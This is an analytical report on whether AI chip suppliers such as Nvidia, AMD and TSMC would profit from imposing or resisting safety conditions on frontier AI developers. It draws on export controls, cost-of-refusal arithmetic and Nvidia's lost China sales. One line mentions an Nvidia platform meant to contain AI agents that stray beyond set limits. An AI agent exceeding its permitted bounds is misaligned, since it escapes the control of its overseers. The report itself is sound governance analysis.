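# Commercial incentives of AI chip suppliers to impose or resist safety conditions on buyers

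## Who sells AI chips, and what a safety condition on a buyer would be

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them), use hundreds of thousands of these chips. Nearly all of them come from a few suppliers. Nvidia is the largest, its American rival AMD sells far fewer, and both rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Because there are so few sellers, each could in principle make supply depend on how safely the buyer develops AI, though doing so might not be profitable.

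*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why control over chips could be used to govern AI. Large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a trained model. Computing power is easy to measure. And a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. Whoever controls the supply could therefore set conditions on buyers, but these reasons don't establish whether a company that depends on chip sales would want to.

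### One chip's route to a developer

Nvidia designs Blackwell GPUs, the generation of AI chips it began shipping in late 2024, but owns no factory to make them. It orders the silicon from TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). Other firms supply the memory and help with packaging, which joins processor and memory into one component. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the BBC in 2023 that one of its processors had 35,000 parts, and listed chips from TSMC, memory from South Korea and packaging technology from Japan, according to Expert.bg's *Главният изпълнителен директор на Nvidia е уверен в безопасността на изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report of the interview.

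The finished GPU then goes into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs usually come in a rack of 72, which costs roughly $3.2 million to $3.5 million according to one analyst firm.

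The buyer of the rack is usually a cloud company. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these are hyperscalers, giant cloud companies that buy in bulk and often design their own chips. The next largest buyers are neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips.

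AI developers are last in the supply chain and often own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide error bars on both. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that their parent companies own. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, runs its own data centres and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

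OpenAI contracts with a cloud company, which contracts with a server maker or with Nvidia, and Nvidia contracts with TSMC. To bind OpenAI to a safety condition, Nvidia would have to write it into its sale to the server maker or cloud company and require that company to include it in the next contract. TSMC would have to start one contract earlier, with its sale to Nvidia.

Nvidia can certainly influence where server makers ship its chips. In late November 2026 it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told their buyers, according to three unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a story from the *Financial Times*. The halt is strong evidence of that influence but weak evidence that Nvidia would restrict sales voluntarily, because it was responding to a new US export rule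 and the same people could not tell whether the halt was temporary.

### Shares of the market, and the alternatives to Nvidia

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's data on chip production. These figures include chips from earlier years, so a supplier's past success inflates its share. Shares of new chips were similar in the third quarter of 2024. The dataset's estimates for that quarter total about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, divided as follows.

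| Designer | Chips | Usual route to the user | Share of computing power sold, third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, H200, H20 | Server makers and clouds | 61% |
| Google | TPU | Google's own data centres, for itself and its cloud customers | 13% |
| AMD | Instinct | Mostly Meta and Microsoft | 12% |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon's own data centres | 10% |
| Huawei | Ascend | Customers in China | 3% |

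These shares are now two years old, and some are less certain than others. Epoch AI describes its numbers for Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, as more speculative, is relatively confident about total shipments of the newer Trainium2, and warns against taking its Huawei ranges literally. The shares also understate how much of the money goes to Nvidia, whose chips cost more per unit of computing power than Google's or Amazon's. At the chip prices in the dataset, Nvidia took roughly four fifths of that quarter's spending.

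Broadcom has no row of its own because the chips it helps make carry other companies' names. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU (tensor processing unit). Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom now plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. A developer that Nvidia turned away would then have a second large seller to approach directly.

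Some developers have better alternatives to Nvidia than others, though. Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. A threat from Nvidia to withhold chips would therefore trouble Google DeepMind much less than it would trouble a developer whose cloud provider relies on Nvidia hardware. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, for AMD and, through Broadcom, for Google, so a condition from TSMC could reach more developers than one from any single designer, but TSMC is also the furthest from those developers in the supply chain.

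### How an export control differs from a safety condition

Most of what anyone knows about chip suppliers restricting their buyers comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, defines in technical terms which chips it controls. Since October 2023 a main test has been performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. A company needs a licence to send a controlled chip to certain countries, or to a firm with headquarters in one of them. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that face separate restrictions. The countries that matter most are the 22 in Country Group D:5, which Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes as those under a US arms embargo. They include China, Russia,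 Iran and North Korea.

Renting was the weak point in the rules, which restricted shipments to Chinese companies but left it less clear whether those companies could use the same chips remotely, in a data centre in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how BIS addressed this in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a customer's failure to supply information counts as a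 warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers therefore have to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who the customer is, who owns it, and whom it serves.

A safety condition is a term of sale, set by the supplier, that depends on how safely the buyer develops or uses AI. Suppose Nvidia tells a developer in California that it will ship the next racks only after an outside evaluator has tested whether the developer's newest model can break into computer systems. That would be a safety condition. The export rules, which the state sets, require no such test, even of a reckless American developer. Under the November rule, however, a Malaysian data centre would need a licence to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a developer headquartered in Beijing, no matter how careful that developer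 is.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have taken into account, among other things, "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient", as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney quote it. The concern was that chips might reach unauthorized users, not that an authorized buyer might train something dangerous. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

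Safety conditions could take several forms. In rising order of severity:

1. Contract terms. The buyer promises, say, to follow its own published safety policy. The supplier does nothing further unless a breach comes to light. The nearest thing in export law is the notice that a seller must now give, telling the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence.
2. Disclosure or audit. The buyer hands over test results and incident reports, or lets in an outside auditor, before the chips ship. Exporters already have to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre runs on its customers.
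3. Priority in allocation. A supplier with more orders than chips serves first the buyers that meet its standard. Nobody loses an order outright, but a careless developer waits. This works only while chips are scarce.
4. Monitoring after sale. The supplier goes on checking what the installed chips do, by visits or by technical means, and reserves the right to react.
5. Refusal. The supplier turns down the order or halts deliveries.

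Nvidia reportedly already does something like the last two for export reasons. Reuters' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* relays a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia keeps a "white list" of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia staff visit data centres, verify contracts and interview end users. More than half of the previous customers failed the first review and came off the list, though they can reapply. Reuters could not verify the report, which rests on three anonymous sources.

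If the account is right, the questionnaires, the inspectors and the list already provide much of what a supplier would need to impose safety conditions. The supplier would still need a different standard for judging buyers. A company's ownership may be hard to discover, but it is a fact, and the law defines which owners disqualify a buyer, whereas "unsafe" has no comparable definition. Nvidia also tightened its checks under pressure from Washington, with oversight and political backing from the Commerce Department. A supplier that refused a domestic customer on safety grounds would have to defend the decision alone, and its American competitors could take the order.

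### Where the suppliers stand

In a London interview in October 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, and he replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." King (2026), in *Would halt chip supply to buyers who develop unsafe AI*, reports that he then qualified this answer. He said that Nvidia would talk to the customer first, that it does not run other people's companies, that its technology is general-purpose, and that "there's a limit to the judgment we apply" to how others use it. He also said that the current level of concern about AI safety was not warranted.

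This commits Nvidia to very little. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*, a Czech report on the interview, notes that nothing so far indicates what criteria Nvidia would use to recognise unsafe AI. If the general-purpose argument holds, it also counts against milder conditions such as an audit clause, which would still require a supplier to judge its customers. But Huang did give up the position that a customer's conduct is none of a chip company's business, so a critic can now more easily ask Nvidia where it draws the line.

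Huang, who made the statement, is again Nvidia's chief executive. Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November over extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy, and that the board reinstated him eleven days later. In between, the board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security risks and trade compliance, including export controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). The committee would not obviously review an American customer with careless training practices.

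Nvidia has pledged $250 million in computing time to British safety research over five years. It has also launched a platform for keeping AI agents within set limits. Part of the platform runs on Nvidia's own BlueField-4 chips, and the company claims this part can isolate a straying agent within milliseconds. Both efforts may be useful, but neither puts a customer's order at risk, and the platform gives customers a reason to buy more Nvidia hardware.

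AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke about safety in Taipei the same month. According to Stan (2026), in *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*, she wanted companies to "work together as an ecosystem", called AI "incredibly good for the world" and said she did not believe it would harm people. She also praised the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Stan describes as having no statutory authority and no budget. Working together could include setting common terms of sale, but her remark is so vague that this reading is generous.

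TSMC's closest comparable remark is about AI use in its own offices. 李's *研发作用有限*, citing Bloomberg, reports a talk in which TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, compared AI to a three-year-old superman, very strong and unable to tell right from wrong. Mii was answering a student's question about AI at work, and he worried that employees might leak TSMC's secrets. The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand, would 'like' to hike prices* quotes its chief executive, C.C. Wei, telling reporters in June, "We are doing our best to ensure TSMC does not become a bottleneck." Wei was talking about capacity, but a foundry that imposed safety conditions on its customers would be deliberately making itself a bottleneck.

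### The incentives to weigh

Statements like these cost nothing to make. What a supplier would do when a large customer misbehaved depends on several pressures:

- Lost sales. A refused order costs the profit on it, unless another buyer takes the chips at once.
- Rivals. Displacement, the share of a refused order that the buyer obtains from another supplier, decides whether a refusal makes anyone safer or merely moves the revenue.
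- The race between developers. Companies that fear falling behind buy more chips, and buy them sooner, so a condition that slowed the race could shrink the market.
- Stakes in customers. A supplier that owns shares in a developer, or lends to it, has more influence over it and more to lose by cutting it off.
- Sight of end use. A chip company several contracts away from the developer may not know what its chips are doing, and finding out costs money.
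- Liability and reputation. Courts or the public might blame a supplier for what a customer did, though a supplier that inspects its customers may find it harder to plead ignorance.
- Backlash. An AI disaster could bring laws or public hostility that cut demand for chips for years, and the largest seller would lose the most.

A common code for all suppliers would change the second of these most directly, because a developer that Nvidia refused could no longer place the same order with AMD or Broadcom.

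## What a refused sale costs when chips are scarce

A refused order looks like money thrown away. But a supplier with a queue of buyers can sell the same chips to the next one. It then loses only the difference between the two deals, plus whatever the refused buyer would have bought from it later. As a formula:

C = A − B + L

- C is the cost of the refusal to the supplier.
- A is the profit on the refused order.
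- B is the profit on the order that takes its place. If nobody else wants the chips, B is zero.
- L is the profit on later orders that the refused buyer now places elsewhere.

A hypothetical order of 100,000 chips at $40,000 each would bring in $4 billion. At a gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of making the chip) of 75%, $3 billion of that would be gross profit. The price and margin are realistic. AllMind AI's *"Blackwell Sales Are Off the Charts" for Nvidia* puts the company's high-end chips at roughly $30,000 to $40,000, and Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026.

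If the supplier has no other buyer and so never makes the chips, the refusal costs that $3 billion. If the next buyer in the queue takes the whole order but pays 2% less, B is $2.92 billion and the refusal costs $80 million. The margin doesn't affect the second figure, because a supplier that resells the whole order loses only the discount.

| What happens to the 100,000 chips | B | Cost of the refusal, leaving out L |
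|---|---|---|
| Next buyer takes all, same price | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Next buyer takes all, 2% less | $2.92 billion | $80 million |
| Next buyer takes nine tenths, 2% less; the supplier never makes the rest | $2.63 billion | $372 million |
| No other buyer; the supplier never makes the chips | Zero | $3 billion |
| No other buyer; the supplier has already made the chips and cannot sell them | A loss of $1 billion | $4 billion |

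The last row describes a real possibility, because Nvidia commits to buying parts long before it ships a system. According to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia recorded a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year for surplus stock and purchase obligations on the H200, an older chip it had permission to sell in China.

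So the same refusal can cost the supplier from nothing to $4 billion, depending almost entirely on whether another buyer is waiting for the chips.

### How scarce the chips are

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The order in the example would be about 3.5% of that quarter's revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia might pay its suppliers in advance to help them expand.

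Nvidia's forecast is better evidence of scarcity than this growth, since a company can double its sales while it still has plenty of unsold stock. Nvidia raised its expected growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from about 70% to 75%, citing stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure. If new capacity raises the sales forecast, Nvidia must expect to have buyers for the additional chips.

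Memory seems to be in the shortest supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and the company attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Packaging is also scarce, and so are substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the server. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists an agreement of nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, billions more for packaging at SPIL, and a plan to raise the substrate capacity that Kinsus reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level.

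Nvidia has promised all of this money to its suppliers. Such commitments differ from customer orders and guarantee no revenue, as Libnanews points out in *Nvidia: Who buys its data centre equipment?* (2026). They show that Nvidia is betting heavily on continued demand, but not how many buyers are waiting or for how long.

Nvidia's executives have described the supply shortage in much stronger terms than the company has in its filings. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* reports that Huang told an event in London in October that supply and demand would eventually harmonise, "but not today", and that demand for AI infrastructure would exceed the supply of components for years. He was arguing against fears of a bubble on a day when Nvidia's shares were falling, so he had a reason to sound confident. Nvidia (2026) claimed only "certain supply constraints"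 in its August quarterly report to the US securities regulator, where a misstatement can bring legal trouble.

AMD provides some independent evidence of the shortage. Stan reports that Su said in October that AMD had increased its supply during the year but demand still exceeded it. Like Huang, she has an interest in describing a strong market. But AMD would gain from serving any Nvidia customer who was tired of waiting, and apparently it couldn't serve them all either.

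Nvidia warned in its August filing that customers need land, power, buildings and capital before they can use its chips, and that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects. The next cloud company in the queue may therefore lack the space or power to run 100,000 chips. The supplier would then have to wait for B, or split the order among several smaller buyers. I would guess that Nvidia could currently sell most of a refused order to other buyers within a quarter or two, but nobody outside the company can see its order book.

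### The export rule of November 2026 as a test

BIS's remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is the clearest test of the formula so far, because it put sales to a whole group of Nvidia's buyers in doubt at once. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. On the earnings call a day after the rule came out, Kress said it would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand for advanced chips.

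Jefferies' range is modest relative to Nvidia's expected revenue. Nvidia's reported sales and its own forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the fiscal year to January 2028, and the range is 6% to 8% of that. The German preview *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports that Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated that export controls put up to 10% of revenue at risk.

Kress and Jefferies may both be right. If Jefferies added up the orders that the rule endangers, it estimated the revenue behind A, while Kress was describing the loss that remains after other buyers take the chips. If Jefferies meant the loss after those replacement sales, the two contradict each other. The bank's later behaviour suggests that it wasn't very worried about demand. *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency note, reports that Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis called demand stable after the results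 and kept his "Buy" rating. But he cut his price target from $300 to $250 and said investors would stay sceptical until Nvidia's strategy was clearer after the change of leadership.

Kress had strong reasons to reassure investors five days after Huang's resignation. Her own words, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, were a little weaker than the paraphrase: "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong." But she raised the growth forecast on the same call, and investors will punish Nvidia if it misses it. The forecast for the quarter to January 2027, about $130 billion, also assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

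No results have yet confirmed any of this. *NVIDIA Aktie*, a German market report from late November, warns against assuming that another order can immediately replace every blocked shipment. A finished system configured for one customer may have to wait for a licence, which can delay the revenue until the next quarter even if the sale goes through.

The test applies only partly to a safety condition. It is direct evidence about B, because if waiting buyers can take the chips from tens of billions of dollars in blocked orders, they could probably take those from one order refused to a careless developer. It is much weaker evidence about L. A developer that Nvidia refused on its own initiative would blame Nvidia, whereas a data centre in Malaysia that can't get a licence will blame Washington, and Nvidia's American rivals face the same rule.

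### When the queue disappears

Suppliers throughout the chain are working to end the shortage. AMD plans to increase its supply substantially in 2027, and the packaging and substrate agreements will add capacity for Nvidia. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that Nvidia expects strong demand through 2028, but the company warns in its August filing that its demand estimates can be inaccurate.

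If demand fell short, the purchase commitments that now indicate scarcity would give Nvidia a reason never to refuse a buyer. Of the $390 billion, $321 billion falls due after January 2027. Nvidia would be paying for memory and packaging whether or not it had customers for the finished systems, so the cost of the refused sale in the example would rise from $80 million, in the second row of the table, towards the $4 billion in the last. A safety condition that Nvidia adopted in 2026 might therefore cost up to fifty times as much to enforce a few years later. Developers would know this, and some might wait for a slump.

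### Large customers

Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or about 36% together, according to Libnanews. Concentration has fallen from a year earlier, when four direct customers made up 61%, according to AllMind AI. But the largest of the three still bought about $16 billion of products in the quarter, which at Nvidia's average margin means roughly $12 billion of gross profit. An order of that size is much harder to replace than the one in the example. Nvidia's cloud, industrial and enterprise customers outside the hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion in the quarter, so they would have to buy a third more to replace it, and they include the companies most likely to lack capital.

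These percentages don't measure how much Nvidia depends on any frontier developer, though. A direct customer is one that buys straight from Nvidia, and TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* gives the server makers Foxconn and Quanta as possible examples. A server maker may supply several cloud companies, each of which may buy through several server makers. In its August 2025 filing, Nvidia mentioned an "AI research and development company" that contributed a "meaningful" amount of revenue through direct and indirect channels, but didn't name the company or state the amount.

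Refusing to supply one developer could thus cost less than the 14% suggests, if the server maker keeps its other orders. It could cost more if a hyperscaler that hosts the developer objects and buys less. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, more than half the total.

### Buyers who leave for good

Suppose the refused buyer in the example would have placed the same $4 billion order in each of the next three years. If the shortage is over by then, losing those orders costs the supplier $9 billion in gross profit. Even a 1% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $90 million, more than the discount on the first order, and a 10% chance has an expected cost of $900 million.

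L also depends on scarcity. While the shortage lasts, other buyers replace the refused buyer's later orders just as they replaced the first, and the refused buyer will have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere. The risk is that the buyer spends the shortage adapting its software to another company's chips or designing its own, and then doesn't come back when chips are plentiful.

The November rule may cause some buyers to leave this way. World Journal's *Nvidia終止對中銷售H200 川普政府25%晶片抽成沒了* reports that Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, expects that large data centres that cannot prove they serve no Chinese customers may have to switch to other chips, which would erode Nvidia's market share. On the November call an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its share against the hyperscalers' own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that she avoided the question.

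Milder conditions carry less of this risk. A buyer that passes an audit but gets its chips three weeks late has little reason to redesign its data centres. The supplier pays the full cost of a refusal only if the buyer fails the audit and won't correct the problem.

### What other buyers would conclude

The formula covers only the refused buyer and its replacement. In a shortage, however, a supplier can reward customers through its decisions about who gets chips, and all of them watch how it treats the others. If Nvidia dropped one buyer over a safety dispute, a hyperscaler planning a data centre three years ahead might decide to rely on Nvidia a little less.

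Nvidia's pricing gives a rough idea of how much it values a reputation for reliability. Component costs have risen, but Kress said the company had honoured many purchase orders at the agreed prices. Partly as a result, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. On revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce the quarter's gross profit by $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion. Some of the fall may come from the launch of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and some of the agreed prices may have been legally binding. Even so, the reduction is dozens of times the $80 million in the example. A supplier willing to give up that much to keep its word would worry far more about how a refusal looked to its other customers than about reselling the chips.

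A refusal would look worse if buyers could not have seen it coming. If a supplier publishes a standard in advance, applies it only to new orders and uses it for every customer, buyers can treat it as another term of sale and plan to meet it. Huang's answer in October was that there would be a conversation first and then perhaps a halt, which gives buyers nothing to plan around.

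## What Nvidia's lost sales in China show about the cost of restricting buyers

No chip supplier is known to have cut off a developer on safety grounds, so nobody has measured L, the profit a supplier loses by refusing a buyer. The closest evidence comes from China. US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers since 2022, and Nvidia has given figures for much of what it lost. Those figures are only a rough guide to L, because the controls differ from a supplier's own safety condition in several ways, some of which make the figures too high and some too low.

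### From the A100 to the H200

According to Nvidia's August 2026 filing, the US government announced in August 2022 that exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, would need a licence. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to fall just outside the rule. In October 2023 the government extended the licence requirement to both, to several other Nvidia products, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Nvidia next designed the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory, so it was better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

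In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy. Going by the figures in its filings, this lowered its gross margin for the quarter from about 71% to 61%. In May the company told investors it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the quarter to July. Its revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so if the forecast was right, the rule cut Nvidia's sales by about 15%.

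AMD also lost sales because its chip for the Chinese market, the MI308, needed a licence from April 2025. AMD estimated a charge of about $800 million for stock and purchase commitments, and told investors it expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue over the year. It later sold some MI308s in China under licence.

The US government began granting licences to sell H20 chips to China in August 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. The levy hardly mattered, because almost nobody bought the chips. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under those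 licences, 15% of which is about $9 million.

President Trump then offered China a better chip. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi, he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule that also covered AMD's MI325X. Financial Express (2026) lists its conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
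- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- A third party in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips paid a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on the way to China.

Nvidia reports that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers. On a $30,000 chip with a 75% gross margin, a 25% tariff on the full price would take $7,500 of the $22,500 gross profit, or a third. Customs officers may value the chip at less than its selling price, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

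Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The article cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Even at $20,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion, several times the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as revenue or the count is wrong.

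Even so, sales under licence were growing. They were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, and $2.4 billion, or about 2% of total revenue, in the quarter to October. On 17 November Kress told analysts, without giving a reason, that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China".

### Whether the November halt was a voluntary refusal

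If Nvidia chose to stop selling AI chips to China, this is the closest recorded case to a chip supplier turning away buyers its government had approved. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first", CBS News reports. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the same day that the next chief executive would need to "navigate those waters very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Both remarks suggest that Nvidia gave up some revenue to protect its standing in Washington.

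When Nvidia halted the shipments, it may have given up sales that it was about to lose anyway. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The scandal over Huang had also put the company under unusual pressure. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

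The cost was modest on either explanation. Nvidia dropped a business worth about $10 billion a year at its latest rate and raised its growth forecast on the same call. This fits the idea that refusing to sell costs a supplier little during a shortage. It doesn't show that Nvidia would give up sales for safety, because here it stood to gain goodwill from the government that decides where it may sell.

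### China's share of revenue

The full-year figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, and the 2026 figures come from its August filing. In both, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer is headquartered.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
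| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Figures for the year in which the first ban took effect are available only under an older counting method, and they aren't comparable with those from the newer one. By the older method, Nvidia's revenue from China was $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, and $10.3 billion and $17.1 billion in the next two years, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026). So it nearly tripled in the two years after the US government barred Nvidia's best chips.

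Chinese customers evidently bought the weaker versions in large numbers. Some probably bought early because they expected another ban, and they would surely have bought more if Nvidia could have offered them its full range. Still, Nvidia's business in China grew under limits on which chips it could sell there, and its revenue from China fell only after Washington restricted the H20, its last competitive AI chip for that market. A supplier that wanted to pressure a careless developer could similarly delay selling it the newest chips while continuing to sell it older ones. The Chinese record suggests that this would cost the supplier far less than refusing to sell at all, though it would also restrain the developer less.

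The table understates how far sales of AI chips fell. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in China accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue, but less than $0.9 billion of that came from licensed Hopper chips. Nvidia can still sell gaming and workstation chips in China without a licence, and a server maker based in China or Hong Kong may be buying for data centres elsewhere. Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips.

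### Demand elsewhere

Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell by $5.4 billion in the year to January 2026, while its revenue from all other customers rose by $90.8 billion. Most of that increase would have come anyway, since an American cloud company doesn't buy more chips because a Chinese one buys fewer. But Nvidia had more demand than it could serve, so it could use the memory, packaging and foundry capacity freed by lost Chinese orders to supply other buyers.

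In February 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the quarter to April, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. It reported $81.6 billion.

Limits on chip supply make the largest estimate of Nvidia's loss doubtful. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, which would mean $37.5 billion of gross profit at a 75% margin. The same summary describes cloud companies as sold out and lists memory and foundry capacity among the limits on supply. Sales to China would have added $50 billion to Nvidia's revenue only if it could have made that many more chips. Otherwise, many of the chips would have come out of other customers' allocations. The condition protecting American supply in the H200 rule makes sense only if officials saw the same risk.

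Other buyers did not take the unsold H20s, however. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese customers under a particular rule, and when the rule changed it wrote off $4.5 billion. This matches the bottom row in the worked example of the 100,000-chip order, where the supplier has already made the chips and can't sell them. A developer in California orders the same Blackwell racks as everyone else, so if Nvidia refused it, another buyer could take the racks. The H20 charge is therefore a poor guide to the cost of refusing a buyer on safety grounds, unless the supplier has built a special product for restricted buyers.

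### A law that applied to every American supplier

When Nvidia lost the right to sell H20s in China, AMD also lost the right to sell MI308s there. Chinese cloud companies couldn't legally switch to AMD, and the Chinese alternatives were weaker, so buyers had to wait or make do with less. An American developer that Nvidia refused over safety would have much better options, because it could legally move all its business to a rival product such as AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. Nvidia's losses in China therefore probably understate what a supplier would lose by refusing a buyer on its own.

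The Chinese buyers' later behaviour supports this. After more than three years of bans and weakened products, some of the largest Chinese internet companies had reason to resent Nvidia as an unreliable supplier, but they took H200s as soon as both governments let them. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new limit on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If refused buyers generally returned once the refusal ended, L would be small. But Nvidia's chips were the best these companies could get, and they blamed Washington for the interruption. A developer that had spent two years adapting its software to TPUs after Nvidia judged it unsafe would have less reason to return.

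### A country rather than a developer

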